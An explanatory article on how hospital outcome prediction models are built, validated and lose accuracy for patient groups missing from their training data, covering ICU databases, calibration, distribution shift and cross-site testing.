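# How well clinical outcome prediction models work for patient groups missing from their training data

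## How hospital outcome prediction models are built and tested

A clinical outcome prediction model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of a later event, such as death in hospital, sepsis (organ failure caused by infection), kidney injury or readmission. Models range from short regression formulas to neural networks that take in hours of bedside measurements. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, and notes that very few reach routine use.

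Developers build each hospital outcome prediction model from the records of a particular set of past patients, called its training data. Hospitals then use the model for patients who may differ from that set, perhaps because they live in another country, or because they are children and the training data included only adults. The developers' choice of whose records to use, often made for sensible reasons, partly determines how accurate the predictions are for these patients.

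### From records to an alert

Predicting, 24 hours after admission, whether a patient will die in intensive care is a convenient example because death is unambiguous and the first day of a stay yields plenty of data. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit*, built such models from 334,812 stays in intensive care units (ICUs) in the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

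The first step was to choose the cohort, the set of patients whose records would be used. It included only adults aged 18 or over and excluded stays that were shorter than six hours, had measurements in fewer than four separate hours, or had a gap of more than 12 hours between measurements. That left 311,400 stays.

The model makes one prediction per stay, at hour 24, using only what the record holds by then. This restriction is easy to get wrong. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model meant for use before surgery cannot use measurements from the operating room. Rockenschaub and colleagues also dropped every stay that ended before hour 30, because a patient who is already dying or about to leave at hour 24 is not a useful case for prediction. This exclusion is reasonable, but it removed 39% of the remaining stays overall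 and 60% of those in the Swiss database, where the median stay lasted only 24 hours. The accuracy figures for these models therefore apply only to people who spend at least 30 hours in intensive care.

The predictors were 52 items that all the databases had in common: age, sex, height, weight, seven vital signs, 39 laboratory tests, the fraction of oxygen in the patient's air supply, and urine output. The models did not use diagnoses or drugs. No patient has every test every hour, so the team carried the last known value forward. If there was no earlier value, they filled in the training patients' average and added a marker to show this. That average suits patients from outside the training cohort less well.

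The outcome label was death while in the ICU, which occurred in 12,789 of 188,821 eligible stays (6.8%). A patient who left the unit and died on an ordinary ward counted as a survivor. Other labels, such as sepsis, are harder to construct. The team wanted to identify suspected infection by antibiotics together with a laboratory culture, but two of the four databases had little or no culture data. For those two, the team used antibiotics alone, so the definition of sepsis differed slightly between databases.

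Fitting means choosing the model's internal numbers so that its probabilities come as close as possible to what happened to the training patients. In logistic regression, a common and simple form, the probability of death is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ))

where each X is a predictor value and each β is a weight that the fitting procedure sets. APACHE IV, which hospitals use to compare their ICUs, is a logistic regression of this sort on data from the first 24 hours, as Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) explain in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*. Rockenschaub and colleagues used neural networks, which replace the single weighted sum with many layers of computation and can follow a patient's course hour by hour. They fitted each network on 64% of the stays, used 16% to choose its settings, and held back 20% for the test.

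The study ends with the test. A hospital that wants alerts must also choose a threshold, the predicted probability at or above which the system warns staff.

### What the accuracy figures mean

The table shows ten invented patients and two invented models. Model B gives every patient exactly half the risk that Model A gives.

| Patient | Risk, Model A | Risk, Model B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
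| 1 | 80% | 40% | Died |
| 2 | 60% | 30% | Survived |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | Died |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | Survived |
| 5 | 24% | 12% | Died |
| 6 | 20% | 10% | Survived |
| 7 | 10% | 5% | Survived |
| 8 | 8% | 4% | Survived |
| 9 | 6% | 3% | Survived |
| 10 | 2% | 1% | Survived |

The most widely reported measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random patient who has the event gets a higher score than a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three of ten patients die, there are 21 pairs of one death and one survivor. If the patients who die have the highest, third-highest and fifth-highest scores, they outrank seven, six and five survivors respectively, so the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. Rockenschaub and colleagues reached about this level for ICU death, roughly 0.84 to 0.87, when they tested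 models on patients from the same database used for training.

Model B has the same AUROC as Model A, because halving every risk leaves the order of the patients unchanged. But its probabilities are too low. Three patients died, and Model A's risks add up to 3.0 expected deaths, while Model B's add up to 1.5. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and the rates at which events occur, and a good AUROC is not evidence of it. (Ten patients are far too few to judge calibration in practice.) A correct overall total is not enough, since a model can get the average right while its high risks are too high and its low risks too low. Riley and colleagues therefore ask for a plot of predicted against observed risk across the whole range.

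Poor calibration matters once someone sets a risk threshold. Suppose an alert fires when a patient's predicted risk is at least 30%. With Model A, it fires for patients 1 to 4, which includes two of the three patients who died and two false alarms. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the event whom the alert catches, is 67%. With Model B, the alert fires only for patients 1 and 2, and sensitivity drops to 33%. A doctor who relied on Model B would miss patient 3, whose predicted risk is 25%, even though both models rank the patients identically.

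In this toy case, doubling the predictions corrects them. Real recalibration works on the same principle. Rockenschaub and colleagues used isotonic regression, which maps the model's raw outputs onto observed event rates without reversing the order of any two patients. But recalibration requires data from patients whose outcomes are already known, which a hospital that has just installed a model may not have yet.

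### Internal and external validation

A model tested on the same patients it was fitted to usually looks better than it is, because it has partly fitted chance patterns in their data. Collins and colleagues showed this by repeatedly drawing samples from a trauma trial of 20,207 patients and fitting a model for death within 28 days to each. In small samples, the AUROC on the fitting data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for the full data.

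Internal validation deals with this problem by testing the model on held-out patients from the same source. The simplest method is a random split like the one above. Collins and colleagues prefer methods that reuse all the data, such as cross-validation, in which each portion of the patients serves in turn as the test set. They also object to calling the two halves of a random split "independent", since both come from one dataset. This matters for missing groups because patients in both halves passed through the same wards and laboratories and met the same inclusion rules. If the cohort left out everyone under 18, the test set has no children either, and a high AUROC doesn't show how well the model works for them.

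External validation applies the model, unchanged, to patients from a source that played no part in building it. Riley and colleagues do not count refitting the model to the new data and reporting how well the new version does. They say a test on similar patients elsewhere checks whether the result can be reproduced, while a test on a deliberately different population checks transportability, or how well the model keeps its accuracy when the case mix (the patients' ages, diagnoses and severity of illness) changes. They expect some miscalibration in any external test, and more of it when the new patients differ more from the original ones. When Rockenschaub and colleagues moved their models between databases, the AUROC also fell, by about 0.2 in the worst pairing.

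Even an external test shows how well a model works only for people like those tested. UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, enrolled people aged 40 to 69, so Riley and colleagues warn that the performance of a model tested on it remains uncertain for younger or older people. An overall performance figure can also hide poor results in one group. Collins and colleagues cite an external test in which the Framingham risk score, a cardiovascular model that British guidance then recommended, overestimated risk in men of all ages. They want researchers to routinely report results by sex and ethnic group.

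### The open intensive care databases

Much of the research on transportability uses a few de-identified ICU databases that are open to outside researchers, five of them especially often. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026) pool nine such databases in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*.

| Database | Source | Years | Size | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
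| MIMIC-IV | One hospital in Boston, US | 2008–2022 | 94,458 stays, 65,366 patients | Adults |
| eICU | 208 US hospitals | 2014–2015 | 200,859 stays, 139,367 patients | Adults |
| HiRID | One hospital in Bern, Switzerland | 2008–2016 | Almost 34,000 stays | Adults |
| AUMCdb | One university centre in Amsterdam, Netherlands | 2003–2016 | 22,897 stays, 19,993 patients | Adults |
| PICdb | One children's hospital in Hangzhou, China | 2010–2018 | 13,941 stays, 12,881 patients | 0–18 |

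MIMIC-IV's curators removed newborns in version 2.0, according to its release notes (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Its predecessor, MIMIC-III, still includes them. The eICU hospitals all subscribed to a remote-monitoring service run by Philips, and Pollard and colleagues sampled patients in proportion to each hospital's share of the total. They excluded patients who had stayed only in step-down or other low-acuity units. HiRID covers the full range of adult intensive care, but Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset*, caution that nobody can tell when two admissions belong to the same patient. Surgical stays made up 72% of the AUMCdb stays that Rockenschaub and colleagues used.

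PICdb was created to fill a gap in the other databases. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2020) note in *PIC, a paediatric-specific intensive care database* that MIMIC-III covers newborns and adults but has no comprehensive data on the children in between. Patients in PICdb have a mean age of 2.5 years, and the most common diagnostic group is congenital malformations (25.4%). Nurses in Hangzhou recorded their vital signs by hand about once a day, whereas MIMIC-III has hourly values from bedside monitors. A model trained on adults could therefore do badly on PICdb because of differences in the records, not only because the patients are children.

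### How groups come to be missing

Age limits leave the most visible gaps. Seven of the nine databases that Londschien and colleagues pooled include only adults, and model builders often narrow the range further. *Explainable time-series deep learning models for the prediction of mortality*, which uses MIMIC-IV, excludes patients aged 18 or under or 90 or over, as well as stays of less than 24 hours, leaving 40,083 of 53,150 patients. Children can be missing even when data on them are available. Londschien and colleagues kept the pediatric database PICdb out of the training data in most of their experiments, reasoning that someone building a model for a general adult ICU would do the same. Very old patients who are included may not have their exact ages recorded. To protect privacy, MIMIC-IV records the age of everyone over 89 as 91.

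Hospital databases also leave out people who never reach the hospital, and may leave out others because of how they arrive. MIMIC-IV covers patients who came through the emergency department or went to intensive care. *Clinical differences between Raoultella spp. and Klebsiella oxytoca*, a study of bacterial infections, notes that this excludes patients who arrived another way, such as by transfer from another hospital, and never entered the ICU. Their absence affects models for the whole hospital but not models of ICU death. Women account for about 35% of stays in the two European adult databases and about 45% in the two American ones. Records of admitted patients cannot show how much of that difference comes from who falls ill and how much from whom doctors admit.

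Incomplete records remove people less visibly. Rockenschaub and colleagues excluded all patients from 80 of the 208 eICU hospitals from their sepsis models because those hospitals had no recorded sepsis cases, which they took as a sign of poor recording. Losses can be just as heavy when patients are excluded individually. *U-shaped association between triglyceride-glucose index and all-cause mortality among critically ill pediatrics*, a PICdb study of a blood marker rather than a prediction model, started with 12,881 children and excluded 4,335 because the marker was missing. It also excluded 2,590 newborns and 250 short stays, leaving 5,706 children. Some databases include patients but don't record which group they belong to. Only the American databases record race, so researchers cannot check a model's accuracy by race in the Dutch or Swiss data.

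Finally, which patients end up in the data depends on which countries share it. In 2023 Rockenschaub and colleagues could find only four major open ICU sources, all Western. The 2026 pool of nine sources adds Austria and China, but 78% of its roughly 444,000 stays are from American hospitals, and none are from Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Under 4% of stays are from China, mostly of children in PICdb. The only adults in the pool from outside the United States and Europe are 2,583 patients with suspected infections at a single hospital in Zigong.

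## What it means for a patient group to be absent, and why accuracy falls

Patient groups can be missing from a model's training data in different ways, which affects how much a hospital can trust the predictions. Staff might use a model trained on Boston adults for a 60-year-old man with pneumonia in Zigong, or for a three-year-old with pneumonia in Boston. The man differs from the patients in the training data only in where he is, but the data include no children.

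### New hospitals, rare groups and absent groups

When a model moves to a new hospital with familiar kinds of patients, its training data already include many people like them. The differences are mostly in the hospital's laboratory machines, treatment habits and record-keeping. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) treat novelty as a matter of degree in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*. In their example, one of three outside samples tested only whether a model's results could be reproduced, while the other two tested transportability.

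An underrepresented group is present in the training data but makes up a smaller share of it than of the patients the model will serve. For example, women were underrepresented in the data for a kidney injury model trained on US veterans, most of whom were men. Fitting optimises average accuracy across all patients, so a small group has little influence on the model. Suppose 2,000 training patients look alike on every predictor, and 40 of them belong to a group with a true risk of 20%, while everyone else's risk is 10%. A model with no marker for the group will predict a risk of 10.2% for all 2,000 patients. Adding a marker lets the model estimate the group's risk separately, but with only 40 patients and about eight events, that estimate could easily fall anywhere between 8% and 32%.

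An absent group has no members in the training data. In the same example, the model would predict 10% for them, and no marker or reweighting could improve on that. A developer can at least discover from the training data that something is wrong with predictions for an underrepresented group, but cannot use those data to discover that 10% is half the true figure for an absent one.

Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) make a different distinction in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*. They use "generalisability" when the new population contains the training population, and "transportability" when the two are separate. Taking a model from Manchester's hospitals to all British hospitals tests generalisability, and taking it to general practice tests transportability. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't show whether a patient group is absent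 in the sense used here. British hospitals overall may treat kinds of patients that Manchester's never do, and general practices see many people who resemble former hospital patients.

Whether a patient group is absent depends on the data used to train the model, not on the full database. MIMIC-III includes newborns, but they are absent from the training data if a developer keeps only patients over 18. If the developer keeps the newborns, five-year-olds are still absent, because the database has a gap between newborns and adults. Someone who checked only the age range, which runs from birth to old age, could wrongly conclude that five-year-olds were covered.

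A database can include members of a group and still have too little information to predict their outcomes. If it has 40 pregnant patients and all of them survived, a model cannot learn from them what predicts death in pregnant patients. Any group will be absent if it is defined narrowly enough. A database may include many women, many people over 85 and many transplant recipients, but no women over 85 with a transplant. That gap matters only if there is some reason to think the combination changes the risk.

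Some groups are present in the training data but not identified there. The Dutch and Swiss databases, for example, do not record race, but presumably include Black patients. These patients are not absent, since their outcomes help set the weights of any model trained on those databases, but nobody can check the model's accuracy for them. Partial recording creates a milder version of the problem. *Beyond the Training Distribution*, a 2026 paper that transfers models between eICU hospitals, includes one hospital with a larger share of patients whose ethnicity is recorded as unknown or "other". Accuracy figures for those categories would be hard to interpret, because the people in them may have little in common.

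### The argument that a model can serve an absent group

It isn't hopeless to use a model on people who were absent from its training data. Much of physiology is shared, and a doctor who has treated only adults still knows something about sick teenagers. The argument for using the model rests on three premises:

1. The predictors mean the same thing in the new group as in the training data.
2. The outcome depends on the predictors in the same way, so that patients with the same values have the same risk whichever group they belong to.
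3. The new group's values lie within the range that the training data cover.

If all three hold, a model that gives the right risk for every set of values in its training range also gives the right risk to every member of the absent group. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves a version of this. The proof assumes a model that is right at every set of values, a much stronger condition than being right on average, and real models don't meet it. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, point out that fitting would recover the correct model given unlimited data and some overlap between the training patients and the new ones. With limited data, fitting favours accuracy at the values common among the training patients over accuracy at those common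 among the new patients.

**Same meaning.** The first premise fails when the same entry in a record reflects different things. With Hangzhou's once-a-day vital signs, for example, the latest heart rate may be many hours old, while in Boston it is usually less than an hour old. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* reports simulations of moving a model to a place that measures its predictors more or less precisely. Predictions were too extreme (high risks too high and low risks too low) when measurements were less precise, and not extreme enough when they were more precise, so better equipment can make calibration worse. Developers can investigate this premise without outcome data by comparing devices, units and recording habits.

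A model also assumes that a given measurement indicates the same risk in new patients as in those it was trained on. This assumption can fail even when the measurement is accurate. For example, a resting heart rate of 140 is normal in a newborn but alarming in an adult. The relation between measurement and risk can also differ between patients who appear biologically alike. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, a 2026 study of patients whose colorectal cancer had spread to the liver, gives two reasons: hospitals may treat patients differently, and factors missing from the records, such as genetic changes in the tumour, may be more common in one place than another.

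The training data alone cannot establish this second premise. A child might have the same risk as an adult with the same predictor values, or double that risk. A database of adults would be identical in either case, so no test run on it could distinguish the two. Adding the children's predictor values would not help, because only their outcomes differ. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) calls the assumption untestable for this reason, and proposes checking how much it matters. For an outcome such as death, the method amounts to multiplying everyone's odds by some factor, recalculating the model's performance, and repeating this for a range of factors. Doubling the odds, for instance, turns a 10% risk into 18%. Researchers still have to use medical knowledge to choose a plausible range.

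Groups in the training data provide indirect evidence about absent ones. If the relation between predictors and outcome is the same in men and women, in young and old adults, and across several hospitals, it is more likely to hold for a 16-year-old too, but only slightly more likely to hold for a newborn.

**Same range.** Outside the training range, a model's predictions depend on its mathematical form. Suppose a logistic model trained on adults gives each year of age a weight of 0.04. For a three-year-old, 15 years younger than the youngest training patient, it would predict odds of death 45% lower than for an 18-year-old. A model built from decision trees, which sort patients by thresholds, would treat the child as if aged 18. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) describes the same behaviour in a different field, where tree models return the value they learned at the edge of the training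 range for anything beyond it. The two clinical models would give different predictions for the child, and the training data can't show which is more accurate. Developers can check whether patients fall within the training range using predictor values alone, but they need to look at combinations of values as well as each predictor's range.

A model can still be useful for some purposes when a premise fails. If children had exactly double the odds of death of adults with the same values, an adult model would underestimate the risk for every child. But it would still rank the children correctly, like the invented Model B earlier, so it could help staff decide whom to see first.

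### Four kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds for a simulation with 2,592 scenarios. In its notation, X is the predictors, Y is the outcome and P(Y\|X) is the probability of the outcome among patients with given predictor values. The table adds a fourth kind, changed measurement, which can look like any of the other three.

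| Shift | What changes | Effect on a model that was correct in training |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | How common each set of predictor values is; P(Y\|X) stays the same | Risks stay right within the training range; AUROC can rise or fall |
| Outcome rate | Everyone's risk at given values, by the same factor in the odds | Risks are all too high or all too low; ranking at given values survives |
| Predictor–outcome relation | The weight that a predictor deserves | Risks are wrong by different amounts; ranking can suffer |
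| Measurement and recording | The values that the same patient would produce | Depends on the predictor; both ranking and risks can suffer |

Machine-learning papers usually call a change in case mix covariate shift, and a change in P(Y\|X) concept shift. Moving a model to a new hospital tends to involve several kinds of shift at once. Elayan and colleagues (2025) give applying an adult model to children as an example of changed case mix, but children may also differ from adults in every other row of the table.

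### Why a correct model can rank patients badly

A change in case mix can lower the AUROC even when every predicted risk is right. Take a correct logistic model and call its weighted sum of predictors L, so that the risk is 1 / (1 + e^−L). Suppose that L follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and that the event is rare. The AUROC then follows in four steps:

1. For a rare event, the risk is approximately e^L.
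2. Patients who have the event are therefore a sample of all patients weighted by e^L. Weighting a normal distribution in this way moves its mean up by s² and leaves its spread alone, so their L has mean μ + s² and standard deviation s.
3. Patients who don't have the event are nearly everyone, so their L has mean μ and standard deviation s.
4. The difference in L between a random patient with the event and a random patient without it is normal, with mean s² and standard deviation s√2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(s²/(s√2)) = Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

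The AUROC depends only on the spread of risk, not on the average. In a hospital where s = 1.5, the AUROC is Φ(1.06), or 0.86. In one where s = 0.8, it is Φ(0.57), or 0.71. With the larger spread, a patient at the 97.5th percentile of risk has about 360 times the odds of a patient at the 2.5th. With the smaller spread, the ratio is about 23. Patients in the second hospital have more similar risks, so any model would find them harder to tell apart. Retraining on that hospital's patients with the same predictors would not help, because the model already ranks patients by their true risks, which is the best possible ranking.

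This kind of shift accounts for part of the drop seen in practice. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites an external test of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for the new patients' characteristics raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike. They came from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar people, so this share may be smaller in other settings.

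A model can also perform adequately in a population that is clearly different. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation* tested a model of recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage on a series of patient cohorts. Several cohorts differed so much from the others that a second model could distinguish them with an AUROC above 0.80. The recovery model still separated high-risk from low-risk patients satisfactorily.

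### When the outcome rate changes

Suppose 10% of patients die at the training hospital and 20% at the new one. If the new patients are older and sicker in ways the predictors capture, a correct model's average prediction also rises to 20%, and the model needs no adjustment. If patients with the same predictor values die more often at the new hospital, the model's predictions are too low. The death rate is often one of the few things known about a new population, as *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) notes, but distinguishing these cases requires comparing it with the model's average prediction for the same patients.

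*Against reflexive recalibration* describes a model of the second kind, CHARGE-AF, which predicts atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Its developers built it using data from people in the community, and it underestimated risk among patients of a large academic hospital, who were already more prone to the disorder.

Patients' characteristics can also shift towards higher predicted risk while the actual risk for patients with given characteristics falls. In a study of British and Irish patients from 2001 to 2011, EuroSCORE, a model of death after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6% at the start, when 4.1% died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. Van Calster and colleagues note that by then surgeons were operating on older patients, and anaesthesia and aftercare had improved. The model's AUROC stayed between 0.79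 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

### A simulation of models moved between settings

Van Amsterdam argues that the direction of cause and effect determines whether a model's ranking or its calibration stays the same when the case mix changes, and tests this in the 2025 version of the paper with simulated screening, general practice and hospital settings.

In the prognosis simulation, patients' characteristics cause a later outcome. The simulation draws each patient's risk from a distribution specific to the setting, and the outcome occurs with that probability. The paper describes the hospital as having the highest event rate, but the parameters it lists imply an average risk of 9% in screening and 33% in both general practice and the hospital. The hospital differs from general practice in that its patients' risks are closer together.

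In the diagnosis simulation, the disease is already present and causes the test result. In every setting, the result averages 1 in sick people and 0 in healthy people, with a standard deviation of 1. Only the share of people who are sick changes, from 20% in screening to 33% in general practice and 50% in hospital.

Van Amsterdam trained a prognosis model and a diagnosis model in each of the three settings, then tested all six models in every setting. The prognosis models stayed calibrated everywhere, but their AUROC changed. Calculated from the listed parameters, the AUROC of a correct model would be about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in hospital. The diagnosis models kept an AUROC of about 0.76, because the distribution of test results among sick people, and among healthy people, was the same in every setting. However, the risks they predicted were wrong outside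 the setting they were trained in. The model trained on screening data would give a hospital patient with a true risk of 50% a predicted risk of 20%.

The paper also looks for this pattern in 1,170 published external tests of 342 cardiovascular models. As predicted, the change in AUROC varied more for prognostic models, with about eight times the variance found for diagnostic models. But only 16 of the tests involved diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration figures, so this is weak evidence for the theory's claim about discrimination and doesn't test its claim about calibration. *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* supports the calibration claim with synthetic data. Models that used causes of the impairment stayed calibrated in shifted populations, while models that used its consequences did not, but this pattern held only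 for models that were very well calibrated to start with.

In *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?*, Reps, Rijnbeek and Ryan (2025) trained 475 logistic models to predict nine outcomes, including stroke and heart attack, within a year. They tested each model after changing the database (out of seven), the way of choosing patients, the definition of the outcome, or some combination of these. Their main results use the 237 models whose training data included more than 1,000 patients with the outcome. Choosing patients differently within a single database (for example, taking people who had a flu vaccine instead of everyone registered on 1 January) barely changed the AUROC but made the calibration unstable. Changing the database made both unstable.

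Van Amsterdam's theory predicts the opposite for prognosis if only the case mix changes. The most likely explanation is that more than the measured case mix had changed. People who get flu vaccines may differ from others in ways that a model's predictors don't capture, and van Amsterdam acknowledges that such differences can spoil calibration. Intensive care models are also hard to classify under this theory, because some predictors, such as age, are causes of death, while others, such as low blood pressure, are partly consequences of the illness that leads to death. Developers who move one of these models to a new setting can therefore expect both ranking and calibration to change.

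### When the relation between predictors and outcome changes

In some scenarios simulated by Elayan and colleagues (2026), one predictor is more strongly related to the outcome in the population that supplies extra training data (a weight of 0.9) than in the population the model is for (0.5). In the latter population, a patient two standard deviations above average on this predictor has 2.7 times the average patient's odds of the outcome, but a model trained only on the extra data would predict 6.0 times. The same model would underestimate the odds for a patient equally far below average. Lowering every prediction by the same factor would correct the first error but worsen the second.

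Reweighting the training patients so that their characteristics match those at a new site can help test whether case mix alone explains a fall in accuracy. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* tried this with models that had generally done worse at other sites than at their own, and it helped relatively little. This suggests that the relation between patients' characteristics and outcomes, or the way the sites recorded them, differed between sites, although reweighting can also fail when the training data contain too few patients like those at the new site.

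A successful model can change the relation between patients' characteristics and their outcomes on which it depends. Van Calster and colleagues note that if doctors act on the model's warnings and save some of the patients it flags, its predicted risks for similar patients will become too high.

### When hospitals measure and record differently

Sometimes the patients are the same and only their records differ. At the extreme, a mismatched code can leave a predictor blank for everyone. More often, a model's predictions depend on practices specific to the hospital where it was trained. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC dropped to 0.67 when its testers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight for height, pain and recent falls. It dropped to 0.52, barely better than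 chance, when they also matched the patients on the scanner model and the priority of the order. Much of the network's apparent accuracy came from the circumstances of the X-ray, which differ between hospitals.

Written records have the same weakness. *Against reflexive recalibration* gives the example of notes that mention a relative's cancer only if the relative died of it. A model trained on such notes would weight family history wrongly for a clinic that asks every patient about it.

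In intensive care, the most important case is a test that a doctor orders because a patient already looks ill. A typical example is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Suppose doctors at one hospital measure it only when they suspect shock. Having a result then predicts death, even if the result is normal. Researchers call this informative observation. At a hospital that measures lactate in every patient on arrival, having a result doesn't help predict death. Many models can use whether a test was done as a predictor, including those of Rockenschaub and colleagues, which had a marker for each missing value.

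Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, measured how well this signal works for later patients and at other hospitals. The models used data from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay to predict death in hospital. Pike trained them on 7,762 adults at the Boston hospital whose records make up the MIMIC databases, then tested them on 21,682 later patients at the same hospital and on 43,878 patients at 204 eICU hospitals. The simplest of the three main versions used mostly the latest value of each measurement. The second added summaries of severity, trend and variability, and the third also added the timing and frequency of measurements.

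The table gives AUROC and log loss. Log loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened, so lower is better. A model that assigned every eICU patient the average risk of 12.3% would have a log loss of 0.373.

| Information used | Later Boston patients: AUROC / log loss | eICU hospitals: AUROC / log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 / 0.298 | 0.790 / 0.309 |
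| Plus trends | 0.870 / 0.284 | 0.819 / 0.294 |
| Plus timing and frequency | 0.876 / 0.279 | 0.818 / 0.295 |

Adding trends improved predictions everywhere. Adding timing and frequency helped in Boston but did not clearly help in the eICU hospitals, where the 95% confidence interval for the change in log loss ran from −0.0009 to +0.0036. When Pike weighted every hospital equally instead of every patient, adding timing and frequency made predictions slightly but clearly worse.

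Models trained on eICU data did benefit from timing and frequency, both in eICU hospitals left out of training and in Boston, so the signal was present in the eICU data. This remained true when Pike cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients, the size of the original Boston set. Training the Boston models on more Boston patients didn't clearly help them in eICU. Pike suggests that training on many hospitals' habits may matter more than the number of patients, but cautions that the two databases also differ in other ways.

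Pike also tested the Boston models on eICU records with some measurements deleted. Keeping about a quarter of the measurements, spread over the 48 hours, gave better predictions than keeping the same number at random. The difference in log loss was 0.043 for the model that used timing and frequency, but only 0.007 for the model that used nothing beyond trends. Deleting the last 12 hours of measurements raised log loss more than deleting the same number at random, by 0.032 for the first model and 0.007 for the second. In models trained within eICU, thinning the records to a quarter removed the advantage of using timing and frequency, and retraining on equally thin records restored it. The problem was therefore mainly the mismatch between training and use, rather than the thinness of the records itself. However, retraining made predictions on complete records worse.

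Observation patterns explain little of the overall loss of accuracy in this study. The model without the explicit timing and frequency features still fell from 0.870 in Boston to 0.819 in eICU, and adding those features changed the eICU figure by only 0.001. Observation patterns could have a larger effect for an absent group whose care follows a different routine. Pike studied only adults in American hospitals and kept at least a quarter of the measurements in their records. Going from Boston's hourly vital signs to Hangzhou's daily ones would leave about one measurement in 24.

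## How a fall in accuracy is measured

A fall in accuracy is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a model seems to have failed. Researchers mainly use three baselines: the model's score in internal validation, its score for other groups at the same site, and the score of a model trained on the new patients themselves. This last baseline, called a local benchmark, shows what accuracy was attainable for those patients.

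### Lower than what?

A model's AUROC can rise on a new dataset and still be lower than that of a model trained there. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a sepsis model on eICU that had an AUROC of 0.749 for other eICU patients and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV. A model trained on MIMIC-IV itself reached 0.824 there, so sepsis was evidently easier to predict in MIMIC-IV, and the eICU model fell 0.055 short of what was attainable. (The paper's results section gives 0.741 instead of 0.749 and 0.816 instead of 0.824, which hardly changes the comparison.) The team recommends reporting a local benchmark, which it calls an "oracle", whenever the new dataset is large enough to train one.

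A comparison with the internal score can also make a model look worse than it is. In an invented example, a model built on adults scores 0.85 in internal validation. At a new hospital, it scores 0.81 for adults and 0.74 for children, and a model trained on those children scores 0.76.

| Baseline | Baseline AUROC | Apparent fall for children |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Adults at the same hospital | 0.81 | 0.07 |
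| Local benchmark for children | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The children are harder to rank with these predictors, perhaps because their risks are closer together, and this accounts for most of the fall. Training on children would recover only 0.02. The hospital still has to decide whether 0.74 is good enough to act on, because comparison with a baseline can't determine that.

Comparing groups at the same site holds laboratories, staff and record-keeping roughly constant. But groups differ in case mix, so a gap in accuracy between them doesn't show that the model is poorly suited to one of them. The local benchmark deals with this better, but one trained on only a few hundred children would overfit and could easily score below the imported model. A local benchmark also learns local habits, such as which tests doctors order when they suspect an infection, so part of its lead over the imported model may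 come from those habits rather than from biology.

### Leaving out one site at a time

Testing a model at one new hospital gives a single estimate of its accuracy there, which may be high or low by chance. With data from several sites, researchers can get an estimate for each site by training a model on all sites but one, testing it on the site left out, and repeating until each site has been left out once. This is called leave-one-site-out testing or internal-external cross-validation.

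In *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021) applied internal-external cross-validation to the records of 871,687 people aged 55 or over in 225 English general practices. Of these people, 43,987 developed heart failure. The researchers used each practice in turn to test models trained on the other 224.

The 225 scores can't simply be averaged, because a practice with three cases of heart failure gives a much noisier score than one with 622. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that each site's observed score differs from the overall mean μ for two reasons:

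observed scoreᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here eᵢ is chance error, with a standard deviation sᵢ that shrinks as the site grows. The other term, uᵢ, is a real difference between sites, with standard deviation τ. Each site gets a weight of 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²) in the mean. Two intervals follow, where SE is the standard error of the mean:

- 95% confidence interval: μ ± 1.96 × SE
- 95% prediction interval: μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²), where t is about 1.97 with 225 sites

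The confidence interval shows how precisely the study has measured average performance. The prediction interval shows the range of performance to expect at one new site, so it is more useful to a hospital considering the model. For a model with eight predictors, the mean c-statistic (a version of the AUROC for events that happen over time) was 0.808. The team calculated both intervals on the log-odds scale, where the standard error was 0.012 and τ, the standard deviation between practices, was 0.156. Converted back, the confidence interval is 0.804 to 0.812 and the prediction interval is 0.756 to 0.852. Adding patients would narrow the confidence interval but leave the prediction interval wide, because the practices really differ.

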